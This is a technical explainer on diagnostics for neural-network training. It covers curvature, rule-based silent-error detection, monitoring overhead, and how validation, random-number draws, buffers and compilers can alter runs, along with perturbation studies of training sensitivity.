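The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and curvature describes how that slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian describes the curvature in full, using a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so programs avoid storing it. They can instead multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Repeating this many times gives the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the slope changes fastest. Each product depends on the previous one, so the program can't compute them all in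 parallel.

Curvature can change while gradient statistics barely change. Schneider and colleagues trained an image network whose loss, gradient norm and distance from the starting point stayed almost constant for about 100 steps, so training seemed to be stuck. Meanwhile, the largest curvature eigenvalue fell steadily, and the network then began to learn. This was a single demonstration run, so it doesn't establish that falling curvature generally comes before learning.

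*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses Hessian products to estimate how strongly a training state would amplify a small disturbance. The paper tests this estimate by disturbing saved states and continuing training. The calculation includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters, so a copied gradient alone would not be enough.

### Checking rules instead of computing statistics

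Checking whether training follows exact rules may be a better way to find a programming mistake than watching a gradient norm. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors, which are mistakes that damage training without crashing it. Most came from GitHub issues and programming forums. User code caused 32% of the errors and the training framework another 32%. Mathematical routines, hardware and compilers caused most of the rest. In one case, the program never cleared its old gradients.

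Their main example is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that took 384 GPUs three and a half months to train. The program split most layers among several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of some small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. The optimizer was meant to clip gradients, which means shortening any that are too long. For the small layers, a bug applied clipping on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers did not notice the problem for 10 days.

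Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find such errors. It records what happens in example programs that are presumed correct, infers rules and the conditions under which each applies, and then checks the rules while another program trains. A suitable rule for BLOOM is that the weights of unsplit layers must be equal on all the GPUs that share the model. To save time and space, TrainCheck records each tensor as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the numbers change. Hashes can show whether two tensors are equal, but they can't be used to compute a norm.

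In a test on 20 reproduced errors, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one step of the fault's first occurrence. Detectors that looked for spikes, bad trends or outliers in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found only two. The comparison counted an alarm only if it disappeared once the error was fixed, so a detector could not score well by raising alarms all the time. TrainCheck's false-positive rate was below 2% when it learned its rules from five or six similar programs. Rules learned from a less similar program can raise many more false alarms. In one investigation, 48 of 100 reported violations were unrelated to the fault.

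TrainCheck modifies the program more than copying gradients does. It wraps the framework's functions in logging code and can replace the model and optimizer with proxy objects that record every change. It also interferes with torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, so a user may have to check an uncompiled version of the run, whose rounding can differ from that of the compiled run.

### Time and memory

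How often a diagnostic runs can matter as much as what it computes. If one reading takes c seconds, a training step takes s seconds and the diagnostic runs every k steps, then

overhead = c / (k × s)

For Liu and colleagues, one reading took 1.002 seconds and a training step took 0.0715 seconds. Running the diagnostic every 500 steps adds 1.002 / (500 × 0.0715), or about 2.8%, to training time. Running it at every step would make training about 15 times slower. Peak memory was 11.6 GB during a reading, compared with 5.8 GB in normal training, and taking readings less often doesn't reduce that peak. In a run of 30,000 steps, like Truong's, a reading every 500 steps also gives only 60 points, and a sudden change could fall between two of them.

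Schneider and colleagues timed their tool on a small image network. Statistics such as the norm added almost no time, and those that needed single-example gradients each added up to about 25%. A larger set that included some curvature measures had an overhead of 140%, less than the sum of the individual overheads because the instruments share calculations. The full set, including the largest eigenvalue, had an acceptable overhead when computed every 64th step. These measurements date from 2021 and use a small network and a simple optimizer, so they are a poor guide to the overhead of monitoring a large language model today.

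Single-example gradients can now be recorded with much less overhead, at least in compressed form. *Traceprop* (2026) presents a method for finding which training examples influenced a model. It compresses each example's gradient during training and keeps the results on the GPU until the run ends, so training never waits for a transfer. Compressing gradients from only the last block of the network added 0.3–1.1% overhead in tests on four models. In another test, also calculating how the gradient entries vary together brought the overhead to about 2.6%.

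On a large cluster, collecting the numbers can take longer than computing them. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, a job on 4,096 GPUs produces nearly six million monitoring messages per step. Combining them inside the training loop would take several seconds and roughly double the time per step. The developers instead send the messages to a separate server, and training continues without waiting for the server.

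In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports an overhead of about 9% for language-model "telemetry" that is computed from forward passes rather than copied gradients. It tracks how far a model's answers to fixed texts have moved from those of an earlier version, how its internal signals have shifted, and how evenly it distributes work among its specialised sub-networks. Verma doesn't explain how the 9% was timed or how often the measurements ran.

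| Diagnostic | Reported extra time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues, statistics of single-example gradients | Up to about 25% each | Every step, small image network |
| Schneider and colleagues, larger set with some curvature | 140% | Every step, same network |
| *Traceprop*, compressed gradients | About 2.6% | Every example, including the additional calculation |
| Li and colleagues, differences between workers | "Negligible", with no figure | Eight workers |
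| Jiang and colleagues, rule checks | From none to 63% | 100 rules, nine programs |
| Liu and colleagues, sensitivity | About 2.8% | Every 500 steps |
| *Step 3.5 Flash*, general monitoring | About 0.1 seconds per step | 4,096 GPUs, separate server |
| Verma, internal signals and outputs | About 9% | Frequency not given |

The summary figures for TrainCheck's overhead leave out its larger slowdowns. Jiang and colleagues report overhead as typically below 2% in their paper and below 11% in their conference slides. Of the nine programs they timed, five slowed down by 2% or less. The two largest slowdowns, 40% and 63%, were in toy programs with very short steps, for which any fixed overhead is proportionally large. But a program that trained a language model slowed down by 17%, which is also above both summary figures.

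Li and colleagues call the overhead "negligible", which is plausible for gradient norms because each worker only has to send one number. The cosine requires more communication because it depends on every entry of the workers' gradients, so the workers have to exchange or combine a second full set of data.

### Why a faithful copy can mislead

A copy can match the stored gradient in every bit and still give the wrong impression of the update, because the program may change the gradient several times before using it. Take the two workers with gradients (6, 7) and (0, 1). Suppose the program uses a loss scale of 1,024 and clips the final gradient to a norm of 1. A diagnostic could then record any of these values:

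| Where the diagnostic copies | Value | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| On the first worker, before averaging | (6,144, 7,168) | 9,441 |
| After averaging | (3,072, 4,096) | 5,120 |
| After removal of the loss scale | (3, 4) | 5 |
| After clipping | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

A user of Weights & Biases (W&B), a service for recording training runs, described this problem in the forum thread *Does W&B gradient logger work properly with gradient scaler?* The service's histograms showed enormous gradients in the model's last layer, and the user suspected a fault in the model. The user then printed the gradients before and after the program removed the loss scale. One entry was 354.6875 before and 0.0054121 after, a ratio of 65,536 (2¹⁶), which is consistent with a loss scale. The actual gradients were small, and the logger had apparently copied them before the program removed the scale. W&B staff replied that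 they had passed the report to the product team.

If the loss scale isn't removed, it multiplies every gradient entry by the same number. This makes the norm wrong but leaves the cosine, noise scale and stable rank unchanged. A fixed loss scale would preserve the shape of the norm's curve, but many programs change the scale during training, and each change makes the recorded norm jump even if nothing has happened in the network.

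Clipping the whole gradient also preserves its direction, but it removes the information about size that many people want from the norm. After clipping to 1, a spike with a norm of 500 and an ordinary gradient with a norm of 5 both have a norm of 1. Copying before clipping keeps the spike but can miss errors in the clipping itself. In the BLOOM case, the gradients of the small layers should have matched across GPUs until the faulty clipping step, so copies made before that step would have looked normal.

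Even the gradient that finally reaches the optimizer can differ greatly from the update. Liu and colleagues write the AdamW step as follows, where g² means squaring each entry separately:

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

u = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

θ′ = (1 − ηλ)θ − ηu

Here m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly they change. A hat marks an average corrected for limited history, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The learning rate is η, and the strength of weight decay is λ.

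Dividing by √v̂ changes the direction of the update. On the first step, it scales every entry to a size of about 1, so a gradient of (4, 0.04) gives a u of about (1, 1). The gradient lies almost entirely along the first parameter, but the optimizer moves both equally, so the cosine between the gradient and u is only 0.71. On later steps, old gradients in the averages can also outweigh the current one, as in the earlier example of optimizer memory.

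Weight decay can cancel the gradient's effect. Suppose a parameter is 10, the learning rate is 0.001 and λ is 0.1. Weight decay lowers the parameter by 0.001 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.001. If u is −1, the other part of the update raises it by 0.001, so the parameter stays at 10 although its gradient is not zero.

This difference affected the results of Liu and colleagues, who measured several statistics at ten points in one language-model run and compared them with how far disturbed and undisturbed copies of the run later separated. The correlation with this separation was −0.23 for the gradient norm and 0.98 for the update norm. It was also 0.98 for the learning rate, so the update norm may mostly reflect the learning rate, and one can't distinguish their effects with ten points from a single run. Still, anyone who had recorded only gradient norms would have missed the association.

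A diagnostic can measure the update directly by saving the parameters before the optimizer step and subtracting them from the new ones. Schneider and colleagues' tool reports the length of this difference. *Second-Order, First-Class* (2026) describes Somax, a JAX training library that also computes its optional readings from the applied update. When Somax skips a reading, it returns a placeholder in the same position, so JAX doesn't have to recompile the program. However, the readings that help control the optimizer are in-line.

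Measuring the update can reveal faults that a gradient copy would miss. In one error that Jiang and colleagues diagnosed, a library for training on several GPUs had replaced the network's parameters with new ones, but the optimizer still held the old ones. The backward pass could still have produced ordinary-looking gradients for the new parameters, but the update to those parameters would have been exactly zero at every step.

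## Case reports of diagnostics that changed the run

The best-documented cases of a diagnostic changing a run involve validation, in which a program pauses training to test the network on examples that training doesn't use. Several users have reported on PyTorch's forum that validation changed their training runs, which they hadn't expected because it doesn't update any parameters. These reports show that this can happen, but not how common it is, because people whose runs match with and without validation have little reason to post, and people who never compare runs won't notice a difference.

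### An extra random number

One user trained a network for a single pass through the data and measured an accuracy of 0.7551. When the program also evaluated the network once before training, the final accuracy was 0.7656. With two evaluations before training, it was 0.7631. The user didn't know why. Three results are too few to tell whether the extra evaluations changed the state of a random number generator or the accuracy varied from run to run for other reasons.

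Another user, using PyTorch 1.6 (released in 2020), had better evidence. With fixed seeds, repeated runs of the same procedure gave identical results, but adding validation changed the losses and accuracies. The difference seemed to vanish when the user removed dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal signals to zero at each training step. This suggests that validation had shifted the random numbers used in training. However, the program also shuffled its training data at random, so the shift should have changed the order of the data even without dropout. The user may not have compared the results closely enough to notice the remaining difference.

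To see how one extra draw changes dropout, take PyTorch's generator with seed 42, which produces 0.882, 0.915, 0.383, 0.959, 0.390, 0.601 and 0.257. Suppose a layer has two signals, and dropout removes a signal if its random number is below 0.5. A diagnostic draws one number after the first step:

| Training step | Numbers without the diagnostic | Signals kept | Numbers with the diagnostic | Signals kept |
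|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882, 0.915 | Both | 0.882, 0.915 | Both |
| 2 | 0.383, 0.959 | Second | 0.959, 0.390 | First |
| 3 | 0.390, 0.601 | Second | 0.601, 0.257 | First |

The diagnostic uses up the random number 0.383, so training receives every later number one place early. At step 2, dropout removes a different signal, which changes the gradient and therefore the parameters. The shift continues for the rest of the run unless the program resets the random number generator.

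Programs usually shuffle the training data once at the start of each pass through it. If training uses random numbers for nothing else, a diagnostic that draws a random number during the first pass doesn't change the run until the second.

The user who started the 2019 forum thread *[DataLoader Problem] Problem arises when shuffle = True* saw this pattern. The user had trained a text model for five passes, with validation after each, and then changed the program so that it also made predictions on a test set after each pass:

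| Pass | Training loss, validation only | Training loss, validation and test | Validation loss, validation only | Validation loss, validation and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2600 | 0.2600 | 0.2254 | 0.2254 |
| 2 | 0.2199 | 0.2197 | 0.2255 | 0.2283 |
| 3 | 0.2080 | 0.2078 | 0.2124 | 0.1996 |
| 4 | 0.1861 | 0.1848 | 0.1871 | 0.1826 |
| 5 | 0.1702 | 0.1681 | 0.1936 | 0.1897 |

Each version gave the same results across several runs, so ordinary variation between runs could not explain the difference. The user first suspected batch normalization, but removing it didn't eliminate the difference. Turning off the shuffling of the training data made the two versions agree. Replacing the test predictions with a second round of validation gave the same results as the test predictions had, so the difference came from reading through a dataset one more time, regardless of which data it contained.

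Arul, replying in the same thread, traced the cause to a line in PyTorch's DataLoader, the component that supplies batches. Whenever a program starts reading through a dataset, the loader draws a random number to seed any helper processes. It does this even if it has no helpers and doesn't shuffle. A different user showed the effect without running a network. With seed 42, the program's first random number was 0.882, but after it read once through an unshuffled test set, the next number was 0.383. That is two places further along the sequence, probably because the loader draws a 64-bit integer, which uses up two places.

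Arul's remedy was to save the generator's state after each pass of training and restore it before the next, which makes the run match training with no evaluation. The user confirmed that this worked, but preferred to save the state after validation and before the test predictions, which makes the run match training with validation only.

A recent copy of PyTorch's loader code, in PyHealth's *Source code for torch.utils.data.dataloader*, still draws the number every time, with or without helper processes.

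In *Does a dataloader change random state even when shuffle argument is False?*, a user got "very different results" by changing how often the program ran validation. Someone who replied reproduced the changed batches with a dataset of ten numbers and suggested giving the training loader its own generator. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.dataloader*, the loader then uses that generator for both the shuffle and the seed for its worker processes. This protects the order of the data, but dropout on the CPU would still use the global generator, which the validation loader advances.

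PyTorch's torch.no_grad only turns off the recording of operations for computing derivatives, so random draws inside it still advance the random number generator. In *Can validation code block affect training?*, Aptha believed it turned everything off and asked how validation code inside it could affect training. A reply suggested shared random numbers as one possible cause. Aptha found this convincing because the runs had differed only from the second pass onward, but didn't test it further.

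Code that computes nothing about the network can have the same effect. The user who posted *Resuming from checkpoint gives different results* looked for the cause in the source of Lightning, a training framework built on PyTorch. Before training, Lightning tested the data loader by starting to read from it, which advanced the random number generator. This test happened at least twice in a resumed run but only once in an uninterrupted one. Creating a network also uses random numbers, for its initial parameters. A reply in *Shuffle issue in DataLoader?* gives this as the likely reason that changing a network's size changed the order of the data. A diagnostic that creates a small network, for example to test what information a layer contains, could advance the generator in the same way.

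A diagnostic can change the run even if it works only on copied gradients. For example, a programmer might use torch.svd_lowrank to estimate how many directions a layer's gradient spreads over. This function draws a small random matrix each time, so calling it twice on the same input may give different results, according to PyTorch's documentation. With default settings, a 1,024 × 1,024 gradient requires 1,024 × 6 = 6,144 random numbers. If the gradient is on a GPU, they come from the GPU's generator, which dropout on that GPU also uses, so the call can change which units dropout removes later. In a network without dropout, training may never draw from that generator, and the diagnostic would then not affect training.

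### Saving and restoring the generators

Lightning's isolate_rng saves the states of the global PyTorch, NumPy and Python random number generators, runs a block of code, and then restores the states. In the example in Lightning AI's *seed*, a program sets the seed to 1, then draws 0.7576, 0.2793 and 0.4031 inside the block. The first draw after the block is 0.7576 again, as if the block had never run.

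If training has already drawn 1,000 random numbers, restoring the generator's saved state after a reading lets it continue with number 1,001. Setting the original seed again would instead send it back to number 1, so training would reuse its old random numbers after every reading.

The isolate_rng tool restores only the random number generators it covers. Lightning AI added the GPU generator in version 1.8, so in earlier versions a diagnostic could still change dropout on a GPU. Users can also leave that generator out, and must do so in some helper processes. The tool doesn't restore a data loader's own generator, because that generator isn't global. If a diagnostic reads extra batches through a training loader that has its own generator, the next shuffle will still change. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.training.rng* describes a similar tool, which also covers Python, NumPy, PyTorch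 and the GPU.

Restoring the state also makes the diagnostic and training use the same random numbers. In Lightning's example, both receive 0.7576. This doesn't change training, but the random errors in a reading could be related to the next dropout mask. Giving the diagnostic its own generator avoids this if every function it calls accepts one.

Ignite, another library for PyTorch, limits a diagnostic's effect on the random numbers used in training without isolating the diagnostic. The code in PyTorch's *Source code for ignite.engine.deterministic* sets a new seed at the start of every pass, a fixed number plus the pass number, so validation between two passes can't affect the next shuffle. A diagnostic that runs in the middle of a pass can still change the dropout masks for the rest of it, and resetting the seed later doesn't undo the resulting changes to the parameters.

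### Modes, buffers and settings

Until 2024, validation in Lightning could leave parts of a network in the wrong mode. Users who adapt an existing network often freeze some of its layers and put them in testing mode, so that the running means in their batch normalization stay fixed. Lightning put the whole network in testing mode before validation and in training mode afterwards, including the frozen layers. Some users later discovered that the running means in those layers had changed. The developers confirm this cause in Lightning AI's *Lightning v2.2*. Since that version, Lightning has recorded the mode of every part of the network before validation and restored it afterwards.

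The correction can also change results. Some libraries supply networks in testing mode, and users must now switch these to training mode themselves before training them. Earlier versions of Lightning made the switch automatically, so the same script could train with dropout in an old version and without it in the new one.

An extra forward pass in training mode changes the running means in batch normalization. By default, PyTorch replaces each running mean with 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the mean of the current batch. If the running mean is 2 and the diagnostic's batch has a mean of 5, the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. The training loss and gradients stay the same because batch normalization uses the current batch's mean in training mode, not the running mean. The difference appears only in testing, where a researcher could easily mistake it for a change in how well the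 network generalises.

Other tools have left the wrong settings behind. Lightning's learning-rate finder trains a network briefly at a range of learning rates, suggests one, and then restores the earlier state. PyTorch Lightning's *Changelog* (2022) records two faults in it. In one, the training run used the wrong learning-rate schedule after the finder finished. In the other, the finder set the learning rate to None when it could not suggest one. The changelog also records that a short trial of validation before training affected when Lightning reloaded the validation data. The developers fixed all three faults in August 2022. The entries are good evidence that the faults existed, but don't give the number of runs affected.

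### Gradients left in storage

Because PyTorch adds new gradients to stored ones, a diagnostic's backward pass can change the update. In the earlier example, a gradient of 0.4 moved a parameter from 1 to 0.96. If the diagnostic adds −0.3 to that gradient, the parameter moves only to 0.99.

A diagnostic that runs after the optimizer step can still change the next update. Some programs clear the stored gradients just before each backward pass, which also removes anything the diagnostic left. Others clear them right after the optimizer step, and if the diagnostic runs after that, its gradient is still there when the next backward pass adds to it. PyTorch's torch.autograd.grad avoids the problem because it returns gradients without storing them on the parameters.

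Clearing the gradients after a diagnostic can also be a mistake if the program adds up gradients from several small batches before each update, because it discards the gradients added up so far. The documentation of vak, a library for analysing animal sounds, includes a Lightning hook for releasing gradients before validation. A programmer who runs validation partway through an update needs to check when this hook runs.

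### Running out of memory

*Wanb.watch(model) causing CUDA OOM*, by ambrose, describes a diagnostic that crashed training. The network was training on a GPU with 16 GB of memory and using 11 GB of it. When ambrose added one line to record gradients with W&B, the logging service, the program crashed with an out-of-memory error.

The error message shows that this happened in W&B's code, which ran during the backward pass because W&B had attached hooks to the network. The code was removing infinite values from a tensor to draw a histogram, which created another copy, and the program requested 4.65 GiB when only 0.70 GiB was free. PyTorch had reserved a further 4.17 GiB that it was not using. Together these come to slightly more than the request, so the free memory may have been in pieces that were too small. When ambrose deleted the line that removed infinite values, the program just fitted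 into memory.

The error message shows that the logger's request failed, and the partial remedy supports ambrose's guess that extra copies caused the failure. The program used Python 3.7, which is now obsolete, so the figures may not apply to current versions of W&B. Any diagnostic that copies large tensors can still cause the same problem. A crash is obvious, but the user may respond by reducing the batch size to free memory. Training then uses different batches, so the diagnostic has indirectly changed the run.

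### Reading a value from compiled code

A debug print can change the results of compiled JAX code. In *jax.nn.softmax is inconsistent under jax.jit*, francois-rozet (2024) reported a case involving softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Applied to three numbers, it gave a different answer when compiled. Adding a debug print of one of the inputs made the compiled answer correct.

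jakevdp, a JAX developer, found that the fault occurred on CPUs but not on GPUs, and only with a compiler feature that recognises softmax and replaces it with a ready-made routine. Another participant pointed out that this routine works only along the last dimension of an array. In francois-rozet's array, each number was alone in its last dimension, so the routine would have turned all three into 1. The print probably altered the program enough that the compiler no longer recognised the softmax. jakevdp thought that a later change to JAX had hidden the fault in the same way.

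The report includes the code and the output, so it is good evidence that the print changed the answer. But it concerns a single function and a compiler bug that JAX's developers had already fixed in their main version by the time of the discussion. It shows that reading a value can change a result by much more than rounding does, though not that a diagnostic changed a training run.

Rounding differences are more likely in everyday use. *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency* describes how they arise when a compiler fuses operations. Without fusion, the program rounds each result to 16 bits before storing it, whereas a fused block keeps 32-bit precision until the end. For example, the common 16-bit format rounds 2,049 to 2,048, so (2,048 + 1) − 2,048 gives 0 without fusion and 1 with it. If a diagnostic needs the sum in brackets, the compiler may split the block there,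 which can change the final answer.

PyTorch's compiler decides whether to store an intermediate value based partly on how many later operations use it. In *How to turn off inlining / force materialization in TorchInductor during torch.compile?*, a user wanted to force the compiler to store such values, and a small change to the rule split the user's example into two blocks. A diagnostic that reads an intermediate value adds one more use, so it could change the compiler's decision. In *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, PyTorch's compiler developers describe a more serious problem, in which a program computes the same value twice with different rounding. If later code relies on the two copies being equal, the error can become arbitrarily large. Both discussions support the mechanism, but neither documents a case involving a diagnostic.

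The post *Precision loss with torch::jit::freeze* shows that even an extra forward pass can change a network's output. The user compiled two identical copies of a small network with an older PyTorch compiler, ran one copy twice and the other once on the same input, and got outputs that agreed only to within rounding error. The difference disappeared without the compiler's "freeze" step. The user didn't know the cause, and the networks were not being trained.

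Changing the implementation of an operation can have a similar effect, even without a compiler. PyTorch has several implementations of attention, which add numbers in different orders and so don't always produce the same bits. The faster ones don't return the attention weights, which describe how strongly each word draws on the others. A diagnostic that records those weights may therefore require a slower implementation, which can change the last digits of the training results.

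A diagnostic can avoid changing compiled code by reading only values that the program already stores. PyTorch's *AOTInductor Intermediate Value Debug Printer* (2025) describes a tool that prints the inputs and outputs of each compiled block before and after it runs. This should leave the blocks unchanged, but it doesn't show the values inside them. In an ordinary PyTorch program, the parameter gradients are already in memory after the backward pass, so copying them then doesn't require the compiler to store anything new. In JAX, programmers often compile the backward pass and the optimizer step together. The gradients may then exist only inside a fused block, and returning them to a diagnostic can change the code that computes the update.

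## How far a small disturbance spreads through training

Some of the faults in the case reports gave the network entirely different batches, while others could change only the last digits of a few numbers. Even a change that small can grow from one training step to the next. Researchers measure this growth by deliberately disturbing one of two identical runs. Their experiments show what to expect if a diagnostic disturbs training by accident, although they don't involve diagnostics themselves.

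### Disturbing one of two copies

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use a design they call spawn-and-perturb:

1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Add a small change to the parameters of one copy.
4. Continue training both copies with the same batches, the same random numbers and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how far apart they end up.

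Apart from the initial change, the two copies are trained identically, so that change must be the cause of any later difference between them. In older experiments, the two copies received different batches after the split, which added new differences at every step. The newer design works only if training is exactly repeatable. Kwok and colleagues checked this by training pairs without any disturbance, and the two networks in each pair came out identical.

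In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained it again after changing the last bit of one randomly chosen weight in the first layer, the smallest change a computer can represent. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points, and after three passes they were 41.27% and 30.85%. At the end of training, after 500 passes, they were 90.12% and 90.0%.

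A result from one pair of networks could be due to chance, so Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight. On average, two of these networks gave different answers for 10.6% of the test images. The figure was about the same, 10.7%, when every source of randomness varied, including the initial parameters and the order of the data.

After a one-bit change, linear models stayed close to the original throughout training, and no test prediction changed. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to make training unstable. A diagnostic that adds a rounding error could therefore seem harmless in a test on a linear model and still change the outcome for a deeper network.

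### Different solutions

Two networks can have different parameters but do almost the same thing, so Kwok and colleagues also measured the loss barrier. They draw a straight line between the final parameters of the two networks, θ and θ′, and compute the loss L at points along it:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of a network part of the way along the line, and the other two terms subtract the weighted average of the losses at the ends. For example, if a network has one parameter θ and its loss is (θ² − 1)², the loss is 0 at θ = 1 and θ = −1 but 1 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1. A high barrier means that the two runs ended in separate valleys of the loss. If the barrier is zero, one can average the two networks' parameters without a penalty in loss.

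Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, another small image network, on CIFAR-10. They disturbed the weights either in random directions or along the gradient from one extra batch. The second kind of disturbance resembles the effect of a diagnostic that leaves a gradient in storage. At the start of training, extra-batch disturbances only 0.01% of the size of the initial weights led to large barriers. Changing a single weight by much less than the noise from non-deterministic hardware also led to large barriers.

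High barriers could arise merely because the two networks' neurons are in a different order. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function, but averaging its parameters with those of the original version can produce a network that performs badly. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering of the neurons that would bring each pair of networks closer together. This didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, though a better search might find a reordering that works.

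The distance between two runs is a poor measure of how large the original disturbance was. Kwok and colleagues found that the curves for disturbances of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable, and that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. In a simple model of chaos, by contrast, the distance grows by a fixed factor at each step, so a disturbance 100 times larger leaves the runs 100 times further apart. If two runs with and without a diagnostic end far apart, the cause could therefore be a serious programming error or a difference in one rounded digit.

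### How the effect changes during training

Kwok and colleagues found that disturbances made after about 125 of 25,000 training steps (0.5%) led to much lower barriers than those made at the start. By the halfway point, only a disturbance of 10% of the initial weights' size still produced a barrier. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start, or using a wider network with fewer layers, made training more stable. Combining the two helped further but didn't remove the barriers after disturbances at the very start. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

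Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar change using the same basic design in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They disturbed one of two copies by 10⁻⁷ at various times. For VGG-16, a larger image network, disturbances before about step 2,500 led to barriers and different predictions, while later ones had much less effect. For ResNet-20, they place the change between about steps 100 and 500. The length of the sensitive period therefore depends on the network, and a test that switches on a diagnostic only late in training may miss a fault that would matter early on.

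An older result seems to conflict with such rapid fading. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let their random choices differ. The final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start, and the variation fell only gradually as they kept the runs identical for longer. The results may differ because Summers and Dinneen gave the runs different random choices at every later step rather than a single disturbance, and because they measured the spread in accuracy rather than the barrier.

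The barrier can be zero even between networks that differ greatly. Kwok and colleagues took a larger network, already trained on one set of photographs, and trained it further on CIFAR-10. After a disturbance of 0.001% of the initial weights' size near the start of this further training, the final barrier was 0.00, but the distance between the two sets of parameters was 39.4. A disturbance 1,000 times larger gave the same barrier and a distance of 40.4. In both cases the runs ended in the same valley but were far from bitwise identical.

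Language models didn't always become more stable with more training. Kwok and colleagues trained several saved versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, on new tasks. On two of the tasks, the version that had already been trained the longest had the highest barriers.

### A disturbance inside Adam

Liu and colleagues studied larger language models trained with AdamW, a more complicated optimizer. They trained a model with 76.8 million parameters on web text for 5,000 steps, and continued training OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, for 2,000 steps. They describe the training state by the weights θ and AdamW's two running averages, or moments, m and v.

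The AdamW equations given earlier show how a disturbance in one of these spreads to the others. Write δ for a small difference between two copies. A difference in the weights first changes the gradient g by h = Hδθ, where H is the Hessian. For each parameter, the rest of the step then gives

δm′ = β₁δm + (1 − β₁)h

δv′ = β₂δv + 2(1 − β₂)gh

δu = δm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − m̂δv̂ / (2√v̂(√v̂ + ε)²)

δθ′ = (1 − ηλ)δθ − ηδu

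The moments carry the difference forward to later updates. Dividing by √v̂ can also make a small difference much larger. If m̂ is 0.0005 and √v̂ is 0.001, then u is 0.5, and a disturbance that raises m̂ by 0.0001 raises u to 0.6. If √v̂ were 1, the same disturbance would raise u by only 0.0001. A network can therefore be very sensitive to small disturbances even while its loss is falling smoothly.

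Liu and colleagues turn these equations into a sensitivity score for a saved checkpoint. They start with a random small difference in the weights and follow it through three simulated steps on one batch, without changing the checkpoint. To put everything on one scale, they compare the difference in the weights with the size of the weights, and the difference in the update with the size of the update. They also include the fractional change in AdamW's scaling. After each step but the last, they shrink the difference back to a standard size. The score is

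S = (ln n) / K

where K is the number of simulated steps and n is the size of the difference after the last one. The score therefore reflects the response in one step, not the total growth over three. In the smaller model it ranged from 0.163 at step 4,000 to 1.116 at step 2,000, which correspond to values of n of about 1.6 and 28.

### Two checkpoints from the same run

To test the score, Liu and colleagues added a random change to all the weights in one copy of the model, with a total length 0.00001 times that of the weights. They then trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same batches. After 200 steps from the sensitive checkpoint at step 2,000, the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) differed between the two copies at 35.7% of positions. Their answers differed on 16.2% of benchmark questions, and only 0.8% of the texts they generated were identical, although their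 validation losses were almost the same.

The checkpoint at step 4,000 barely reacted:

| Measure | Disturbed at step 2,000 | Disturbed at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between updates after 200 steps, relative to the update's length | 0.960 | 0.039 |
| Most likely tokens that differed after 1,000 steps | About 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Generated texts that stayed identical after 1,000 steps | 0% | 75% |
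| Benchmark answers that stayed the same after 1,000 steps | 87% | 99% |

Disturbing the optimizer's running averages had as much effect as disturbing the weights. Averaged over ten checkpoints, the relative distance between updates after 200 steps was 0.505 for a disturbance to the weights, 0.507 for the first moment and 0.529 for the second. A diagnostic that accidentally changes a running average can therefore alter training as much as one that changes a weight.

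As in the image networks, the size of the disturbance often made little difference. When Liu and colleagues made the disturbance to the weights or first moment 100 times larger, the final separation hardly changed, possibly because small differences grow very fast at first and then level off. In a pilot experiment with OLMo-1B and a different optimizer, a relative difference of one millionth grew to between 0.024 and 0.072 in only three steps. An undisturbed pair in the same pilot stayed identical.

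Changing the batch order had a larger effect. The relative distance between updates was about 1.43, close to √2, the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Held-out losses differed by about 0.5, compared with at most 0.06 after a disturbance to the state. In this model, a diagnostic that used up a random number meant for shuffling could therefore do more damage than one that caused a single rounding error, and the damage would be more likely to show in the loss.

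The 364 pairs cover fewer than 364 independent cases. Of these pairs, 150 belong to tests of a method for stabilising training. Another 118 come from a single training run of the smaller model, and pairs from nearby points in one run are likely to behave alike. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more seeds. The sensitive checkpoint was at step 1,500 in one run and step 3,500 in the other, where the response was much weaker, with a relative distance of 0.236. The contrast between sensitive and stable checkpoints appeared in all three runs, but its timing varied. Sensitivity also lasted much longer than the early period in the image experiments.

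OLMo-1B reacted far less. Averaged over the tested disturbances, the most likely token changed at about 2.3% of positions, and roughly two-thirds of generated texts stayed identical. The model had already been trained extensively and used a peak learning rate 40 times lower, so the experiment can't show whether its size made it more stable.

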